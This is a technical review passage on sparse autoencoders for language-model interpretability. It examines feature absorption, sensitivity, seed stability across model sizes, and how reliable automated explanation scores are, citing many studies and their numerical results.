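This measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the letter's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then, attention has moved the letter information from the word to the position where the model will answer, so changing latents on the word has little effect, and a low measured rate would not mean that absorption had stopped.

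Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was more common in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. They saw no clear pattern across layers. Absorption and splitting were both more common when L0, the average number of latents active on a token, was low. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trends in absorption for three dictionary widths, with both ReLU and TopK designs.

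The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0, so raising L0 does not simply fix the problem. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, and no dictionary's latents matched the linear probe. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same trade-off on artificial activations with known true features, so it isn't specific to spelling.

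Dictionary design also affects absorption. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the absorption measure to all layers and to partial and shared absorption. They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka dictionaries did best on absorption. They are nested dictionaries trained together, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation without the latents found only in the larger ones. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore has to keep firing on cases that a specific latent covers only in a larger one. The Matryoshka dictionaries' advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary width, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse.

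### Does any width find the right units?

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether widening a dictionary only splits the same features into finer detail by moving latents between dictionaries. For each latent in a 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small, they found the most similar direction in a 768-latent dictionary. They called the latent *novel* if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7 and a *reconstruction* latent otherwise. They then added each latent to the smaller dictionary on its own and measured the change in reconstruction error.

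| Type of latent | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a novel latent to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, because it supplied information that the dictionary lacked. One such latent fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no close equivalent. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. Adding a reconstruction latent usually increased the error, because the same information was then counted twice. The wider dictionary therefore both captured new information and divided up information that the smaller one already captured. The exact proportion of novel to reconstruction latents depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask chose somewhat arbitrarily after looking at the data.

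Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) build on this result in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken into smaller ones. The novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but wide dictionaries may contain latents that are not atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the model has only six features.

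To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are another dictionary's directions. They applied one with 2,304 latents to a 49,152-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on the model. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives canonical units and that researchers should choose the width to suit their task.

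The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the latents in large ones are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's latent directions, so those latents may contain a good deal that the parts leave out. Even if the Einstein direction is roughly a sum of other directions, the model may still use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues studied only two subject models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

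Splitting may also follow real structure in the model. In the discussion below the stitching post, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary split into separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one. The weekday direction was close to the average of the days' directions. Both dictionaries describe the concept sensibly but group it differently. A reader proposed treating the narrower latents as alternatives within a category if they rarely fire together, and as axes of a shared space if they often do, as with the feature manifolds discussed earlier.

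This defence works for splitting but not for absorption, because a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" does not correspond to any natural category. At best, absorption might help researchers work out which features imply which others. Chanin and colleagues suggest doing this by using mismatches between what makes a latent fire and the direction it adds, which absorption produced in the artificial experiment.

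### Do latents fire on new text with the same meaning?

First-letter tests cover 26 concepts chosen in advance. *Feature sensitivity* measures missed cases for any latent. It is the probability that the latent fires on new text similar to the examples that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short examples for each latent from 2 million tokens of text. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many made the latent fire. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, so a poor description could not lower the score.

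A low score could mean that the generated text didn't resemble the latent's real examples. Human judges checked this by comparing texts with those examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that had activated it.

In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell as dictionaries grew wider in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka. In a million-latent dictionary, 82 of 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9 had low sensitivity, firing on half or fewer of the new texts.

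Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latents that fired too rarely or needed more context than the short examples gave. This removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the rest, the true decline in sensitivity is steeper than reported.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied width and the number of active latents separately. They trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, and tested whether latents kept firing when a text was paraphrased. For relatively rare latents, those active on 0.5–5% of inputs, the averages were:

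| Quantity varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Increasing *k* from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 15 percentage points, while width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing dictionaries by reconstruction alone would have favored the less reliable ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cutoff after the *k*th latent. At larger *k*, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One latent fell from 128th, just inside the cutoff, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

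They also trained dictionaries with an extra loss that keeps the original text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the extra loss raised sensitivity for rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely worsened reconstruction. It gave no improvement in Gemma-2-9B.

The two studies disagree about the effects of both width and L0. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly with L0. Dictionary design can't fully explain the disagreement, because these trends also appeared across the SAEBench designs, which include TopK. More likely, the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues used paraphrases, which keep the content but may change the wording a latent responds to, while Tian and colleagues generated new texts with whatever the examples had in common. Tian and colleagues also included latents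 that fired only 15 times in 2 million tokens, far less often than any in Huang and colleagues' rare group. Their dictionaries were also much wider, so a decline in sensitivity beyond 12,288 latents is compatible with both results.

### What happens when only the subject model grows?

Very little is known about this. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it is not specific to Gemma, but these results do not establish a trend with model size. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents for both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Comparing models within one family is useful, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

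Other studies have compared subject models at a fixed dictionary width without measuring absorption. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same five designs and six levels of L0 for each model. They measured how well descriptions predicted when latents fired and how well latents steered the model's output. A next step would be to run the absorption test on these dictionaries.

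*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with ten models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with an average of 20 active at once. The autoencoders learn how long each latent tends to stay active across tokens, and this persistence generally increased with model size (rank correlation 0.93). The kinds of latents learned therefore change with model size even when dictionary size stays fixed, but persistence does not measure whether those latents split or miss cases.

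| Study | What varied | Subject models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Width, L0 | Mainly Gemma 2 2B | Splitting and absorption |
| Leask and colleagues | Width | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | Novel and combined latents |
| Tian and colleagues | Width, L0, design | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | Sensitivity |
| Huang and colleagues | Width, *k* | Mainly GPT-2 small | Sensitivity |
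| Wang and colleagues | Subject model, L0, design | Three, 2B to 9B | Explanation scores and steering |
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | Subject model | Ten, 160M to 12B | Persistence |

Even a direct comparison between models at the same dictionary width and L0 would be hard to interpret. The dictionary would be narrower relative to the larger model's residual stream, which should reduce absorption, judging by the results on width. But the same L0 may be a tighter limit for the larger model, which should increase absorption. A study would need to vary width and L0 within each model to separate the two effects.

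The noise in SAEBench's tests does not seem to grow with the size of the subject model. In Chanin's repeated runs of k-sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.9% of the mean for GPT-2 small, 1.2% and 0.5% for two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, and 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates are rough because they come from only five repeats, and the two for Gemma differ by more than a factor of two. The audit did not include the absorption test, so it does not show how large a difference in absorption between two models must be to exceed the noise.

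## Do repeated dictionary trainings agree more in larger models?

A dictionary's latents depend on its width, its sparsity and the random weights that its training starts from. *Seed stability* is the share of latents that reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE on the same activations from different random weights. A latent that appears in only one training run may still help reconstruct activations. But a researcher who interprets it is describing one dictionary, and another dictionary for the same model may contain nothing like it.

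### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers must match them between dictionaries before comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when latents fire, and once on the decoder directions, which latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

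Two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents were trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single training can miss features that another would find.

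In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose also tested GPT-2 and the small model SmolLM, and found that dictionaries trained on smaller models tended to share more latents. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

This is weak evidence for an effect of the subject model's size. All the dictionaries had about 36 latents per dimension, but Llama's had four times as many latents as Pythia's, and within Pythia-160M wider dictionaries agreed less. The conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026), also lists a different text collection for each model's dictionaries. The 42% is uncertain too, because an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gave 53% for the same MLP, dictionary width and number of training tokens. That 11-point difference is nearly as large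 as the 12-point difference between Pythia and Llama.

### How often each latent reappears

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures stability latent by latent. The researchers trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and a billion training tokens. They chose one dictionary as the anchor and estimated a *reappearance probability* for each of its latents:

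$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the anchor, and $\mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder direction of latent *j* in another dictionary *s*. A latent with a match in 76 of the other 95 dictionaries has a probability of 0.8. This rule allows several latents to match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches. The rule ignores encoder directions, so its results are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

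The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if its probability is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. By this standard, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

The unstable latents were less important to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with good descriptions, 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. Typical examples were an unstable latent for words starting with "Tro" and a stable one for the phrase "no longer".

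As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Changing the sparsity method made a bigger difference. ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty and about 62 active latents had only 0.3% unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on three models. Each cell gives the unstable share, then the stable share, as percentages.

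| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
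| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 7.7% / 52.7% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.7% / 64.7% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 1.2% / 54.8% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

### Is Gemma more stable because it is larger?

Near the middle of each network, 8.0% of the 16,384 latents are unstable in GPT-2 (layer 7), compared with 1.3% in Gemma 2 2B (layer 12), a model more than ten times the size. This is the opposite of the trend Paulo and Belrose reported.

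Chance matches don't explain the difference. The cosine similarity between random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.021 in Gemma's 2,304. The best of 16,384 random candidates would typically reach a similarity of about 0.16 in GPT-2 and 0.09 in Gemma, so a threshold of 0.7 is no easier to pass by chance in the larger model.

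Differences other than size, such as layer and model family, could explain much of the gap. Within GPT-2, the unstable share falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. At layer 7 with 65,536 latents, the unstable share is 46.8% for Pythia-160M and 5.1% for this GPT-2, although both models have the same number of layers and dimensions.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents is also narrower relative to Gemma's size, with 7 latents per dimension against 21 in GPT-2. Gemma's stable share at layer 18 falls from 68.1% to 50.9% as the width quadruples, so some of its advantage probably comes from its relatively narrow dictionary. With 65,536 latents, Gemma has 28 per dimension, closer to GPT-2's 21, and its stable share at layer 12 is 48.2%, against 44.7% for GPT-2 at layer 7. In a separate comparison of SAE designs, Gerasimov and colleagues report 52.2% for the same GPT-2 setup, which would put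 GPT-2 ahead.

Gemma's unstable share remains lower after this adjustment, at 2.4%, but sparsity may account for part of the difference. Sixty-four active latents is one for every 12 dimensions in GPT-2 and one for every 36 in Gemma. Halving the number of active latents in GPT-2 cut its unstable share from 9.8% to 5.3%.

A comparison within one model family avoids some of these problems. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries for each of several models, using activations from halfway through the network. Each dictionary had 16 latents per dimension, with 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. After a billion tokens of dictionary training, the stable share was 64% in Pythia-70M and 67% in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M it was 56% after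 500 million tokens. Stability rose with training in Pythia-70M, so the lower share in Pythia-410M may come from its dictionaries' shorter training. GPT-2, which has about a third as many parameters as Pythia-410M, reached 57%, also after 500 million tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It uses Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, the share of latents that dictionaries had in common with the reference did not rise or fall steadily with model size. With BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, the share was 15% in Pythia-160M, 29% in Gemma 2 2B and 18% in Qwen3-8B. With ReLU, the shares were 32%, 47% and 30%.

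This comparison varies the amount of data, and the runs probably started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights. The Gemma Scope dictionaries can't show the effect of changing the seed either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of those dictionaries started from the same seed.

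The amount of training data can affect agreement between runs far more than any difference between models seen so far. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that only 1–4% of latents matched across seeds in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma 2 2B, it used the same layer, number of active latents and similarity threshold as Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that 56% of latents reappeared in almost every run. Borobia and colleagues also required matching latents to be each other's nearest neighbours, but this stricter rule made little difference in GPT-2. The gap is more likely due to training data, since Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million distinct tokens, each at least 27 times, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. In the data-reduction study, the shared portion of Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary rose from 2% to 29% as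 training grew from 5 million to 50 million tokens.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish any general effect of model size on seed stability. A convincing test would need several model sizes from one family, several seeds for each size, and enough training data for stability to level off. Researchers usually train wider dictionaries on larger models, and with a fixed token budget these get fewer tokens per latent, so undertraining could look like an effect of model size.

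### Different latents, similar subspaces

An unstable latent may still describe something that every training recovers. Suppose a group of features lies in a 100-dimensional subspace of the activations, and two dictionaries cover that subspace with different sets of 100 perpendicular directions. If one set were a random rotation of the other, the best match for a typical direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so the dictionaries would share almost no latents despite covering the same subspace.

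Gerasimov and colleagues built a small artificial example of this by generating activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they covered were much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

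Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for most of the variation among the unstable latents of the others. But these latents still use many directions. Their effective dimension, which counts directions according to how much the latents use them, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. In the artificial example, crowding many features into a few dimensions was enough to cause instability, but this may not explain most of the instability in GPT-2.

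As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The SAEs for both models saw their data in a fixed order, which could have made their latents more alike. Since that order produced little stability in the random model, the stable latents in the trained model must depend on structure the model learned. Explanation scores are a poor substitute for this check because they can be high even for the random model.

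### Predicting stability from one dictionary

Training many dictionaries on a large model takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for statistics that could identify stable latents from a single dictionary. The best was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In Pythia-70M, it separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.82, while firing frequency reached only 0.61. A classifier that combined six such statistics reached 0.87.

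Crowded latents were more stable, although the researchers had expected crowding to give each training more freedom to choose different directions. The match was usually the same feature, most often in the most crowded regions, so the stability doesn't seem to come merely from crowded latents having more chances to find some direction within the threshold. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which kept its crowding but destroyed its relation to the other, no pair passed the 0.7 threshold.

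The classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models. Its AUROC on Pythia-410M was 0.82, against 0.83 for a classifier trained on that model's own latents. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's own latents, but only after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's range. If the classifier also works on larger models, researchers could find a large model's most reliable latents without retraining its dictionary, but no one has tested it beyond 410 million parameters.

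### Can training guarantee the same dictionary?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat agreement between trainings as a basic requirement, and that high agreement is possible. They matched latents one-to-one and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. This average is consistent with the low shares of matching latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

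The argument rests on a theorem about sparse codes. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly from *k* latents, no two different sets of *k* coefficients give the same activation, and the data contain enough different combinations of latents. Then any other dictionary that meets these conditions must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that separately trained SAEs will agree.

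In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE *identifiable* if independent trainings give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same coefficients for each activation, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The coefficients can differ even when the dictionaries match, because one dictionary can describe the same activation in two ways. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular unit directions **a** for "blue" and **b** for "square", and a third direction **c** = (**a** + **b**)/√2 for "blue square". An encoder can reconstruct **a** + **b** perfectly with either the first two latents or the third alone.

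To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues require that, for any coefficients **z** on the latents active in a typical pair of inputs,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le \lVert D\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

where *D* is the decoder matrix and δ is small. The blue-square dictionary fails if all three latents can be active in one pair. Coefficients of 1, 1 and −√2 then add up to zero, so the middle term is 0 although $\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$ is 4. Nelson and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, the inputs are varied enough and reconstruction error is low, independent trainings will nearly agree.

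They changed the SAE in three steps, allowing negative coefficients, penalising violations of the condition, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data, this raised the average similarity between dictionaries from 0.61 to 0.999. The results on Pythia-160M were mixed:

| SAE | Dictionary similarity | Jaccard overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
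| With negative coefficients | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative coefficients helped most. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. They tested only one language model, so their results don't show how stability changes with size. However, their guarantee depends on reconstruction error, which tends to be higher in larger models when the number of active latents stays fixed, so the guarantee will be weaker for larger models unless researchers also improve reconstruction.

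## How far can explanation scores be trusted across model sizes?

A latent is of little use until someone works out what it responds to, even if it reappears in every training run. Dictionaries can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to describe them and to score how well each description predicts when its latent fires. They often judge a dictionary by its average *explanation score*. Comparing these averages between small and large models would be an obvious way to test whether scale makes internals easier to understand.

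### From activating text to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline for explaining latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the subject model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires. They then give a language model, the *explainer*, 40 short excerpts for each latent with the activating tokens marked, and it writes a description. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. A second language model, the *scorer*, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other excerpts.

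An explainer given only the excerpts with the strongest activations writes a precise description that often doesn't fit weaker ones. Including excerpts from the whole range makes the description cover more cases, but it can become vague.

Four scores are in common use:

| Score | Scorer's task | Result | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent fires | Correlation with the real activations | Description also fits text where the latent is silent |
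| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt | AUROC | Right kind of text, wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | AUROC | Right token, wrong context |
| Purity | Rate how clearly an excerpt expresses the described concept | Average precision | Description is too broad |

Simulation has this gap because researchers usually compute it mainly on text that activates the latent, even though a typical latent is inactive on more than 99.99% of excerpts.

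Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced this form of purity to check whether a latent's strong activations are specific to one concept. The scorer rates each excerpt 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. They rank the remaining excerpts by activation and compute

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top *j* excerpts that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all such excerpts found by that point. If two of five excerpts express the concept and they rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If they rank fourth and fifth, it is about 0.33.

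One example from Puri and colleagues is a latent that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", which an explainer described as "belt". Purity was high because the excerpts that activated the latent contained the word. The other three scores would probably be high too, since random text rarely mentions belts. Puri and colleagues caught the error with a fifth score, *clarity*, which tests whether new texts written from the description activate the latent. Texts about ordinary belts did not activate it.

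A neuron can also have several unrelated meanings even when its description has a high simulation score. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Puri and colleagues compared the top 10% of descriptions by simulation score with a random sample. The top group was only slightly better on clarity and had lower purity.

All of these scores relate a latent to the text that activates it, so they can miss its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it fires in many contexts where such a word might come next. They argue that this could become a bigger problem as models grow more capable, because predicting when such a latent fires means approximating the computation that leads up to it. A larger model could therefore get lower scores even if its latents had simple effects.

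### Pipeline choices and the ICC

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on arbitrary choices. They used dictionaries for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed to score about 250 latents in each experiment. They varied four things, one at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of ten excerpts from each latent's 100 most strongly activating ones (five draws)
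- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
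| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording a description had little effect, except on fuzzing scores. Changing the corpus or the sample left almost no agreement about which latents had good descriptions. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same latent vary so much that no lasting differences between latents can be detected.

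Topic-specific latents could account for some of the disagreement between corpora, but van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Topic can't explain the disagreement between draws either, because they come from a single corpus. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same description, "algebraic equations and variable assignments", but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 because of noise from the excerpts used for scoring.

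The poor results for fuzzing may be specific to this pipeline. The average fuzzing score stayed between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so the scorer could barely do the task. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that fuzzing agreed better with human ratings (rank correlation 0.69) than simulation (0.60) or detection (0.59) did.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared these four choices with a fifth, the design of the SAE. Design accounted for 15% of the variance due to all five in detection scores on Apertus, and at most 3% in every other case. On Pythia, corpus and draw together accounted for 59% to 88% of that variance, depending on the score. The researchers conclude that a difference between two papers' scores may reflect the pipelines rather than the SAEs. A study could still find real differences between designs by using the same pipeline for each, but which design does better can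 depend on the score. On Pythia, a standard SAE scored higher than a Matryoshka SAE on simulation (0.756 to 0.602) but lower on detection (0.658 to 0.678).

### How a stable average can hide unstable rankings

Average detection was stable across the five draws on Apertus, staying between 0.599 and 0.604, but the ten highest-scoring latents changed from draw to draw. The top tens from two draws overlapped no more than two random picks of ten from the experiment's 159 latents would, which is less than one latent on average. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten stayed the same.

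The average is stable because errors in individual scores cancel out. The detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.049 within each draw. With an ICC of 0.071, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.013 for lasting differences between latents and about 0.047 for noise. Averaging over 159 latents reduces the noise to about 0.004. Picking the ten highest-scoring latents makes the errors add up instead, because it favours latents whose errors happened to be positive.

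The small number of excerpts is partly to blame. The scorer gave yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten non-activating excerpts, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, more than three times the typical lasting difference. Averaging several draws would help. If *r* is the ICC for one draw and the draws are independent, the average of *m* draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

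To reach 0.75 for detection, a researcher would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

Average scores can also be unstable. On Pythia, average simulation was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth. Independent sampling errors would mostly cancel over more than 200 latents, so something must have shifted all the scores in a draw together. The averages also rose and fell in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia. One possible cause is a random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list. Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing the ranking. But the ranking was unstable too, since the ten best latents overlapped across draws no more than expected by chance in either model.

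### Is the larger model's score more reliable?

For detection, Apertus has a higher ICC than Pythia across corpora (0.414 against 0.151) and explainers (0.846 against 0.747), but a lower one across draws (0.071 against 0.178). Over all four scores and four choices, Apertus has the higher ICC in seven of 16 comparisons. These seven include all four comparisons for paraphrases and none for draws.

These differences are weak evidence about noise, because the ICC also depends on how much the latents differ. On the Pile, detection scores had a standard deviation of 0.086 in Pythia and 0.146 in Apertus. Multiplying each by $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}}$ gives a rough estimate of the noise across corpora, about 0.08 in Pythia and 0.11 in Apertus. By this estimate, the larger model's scores were no less noisy, and its higher ICC came from bigger differences between latents. The same calculation for draws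 gives noise of about 0.05 in both models.

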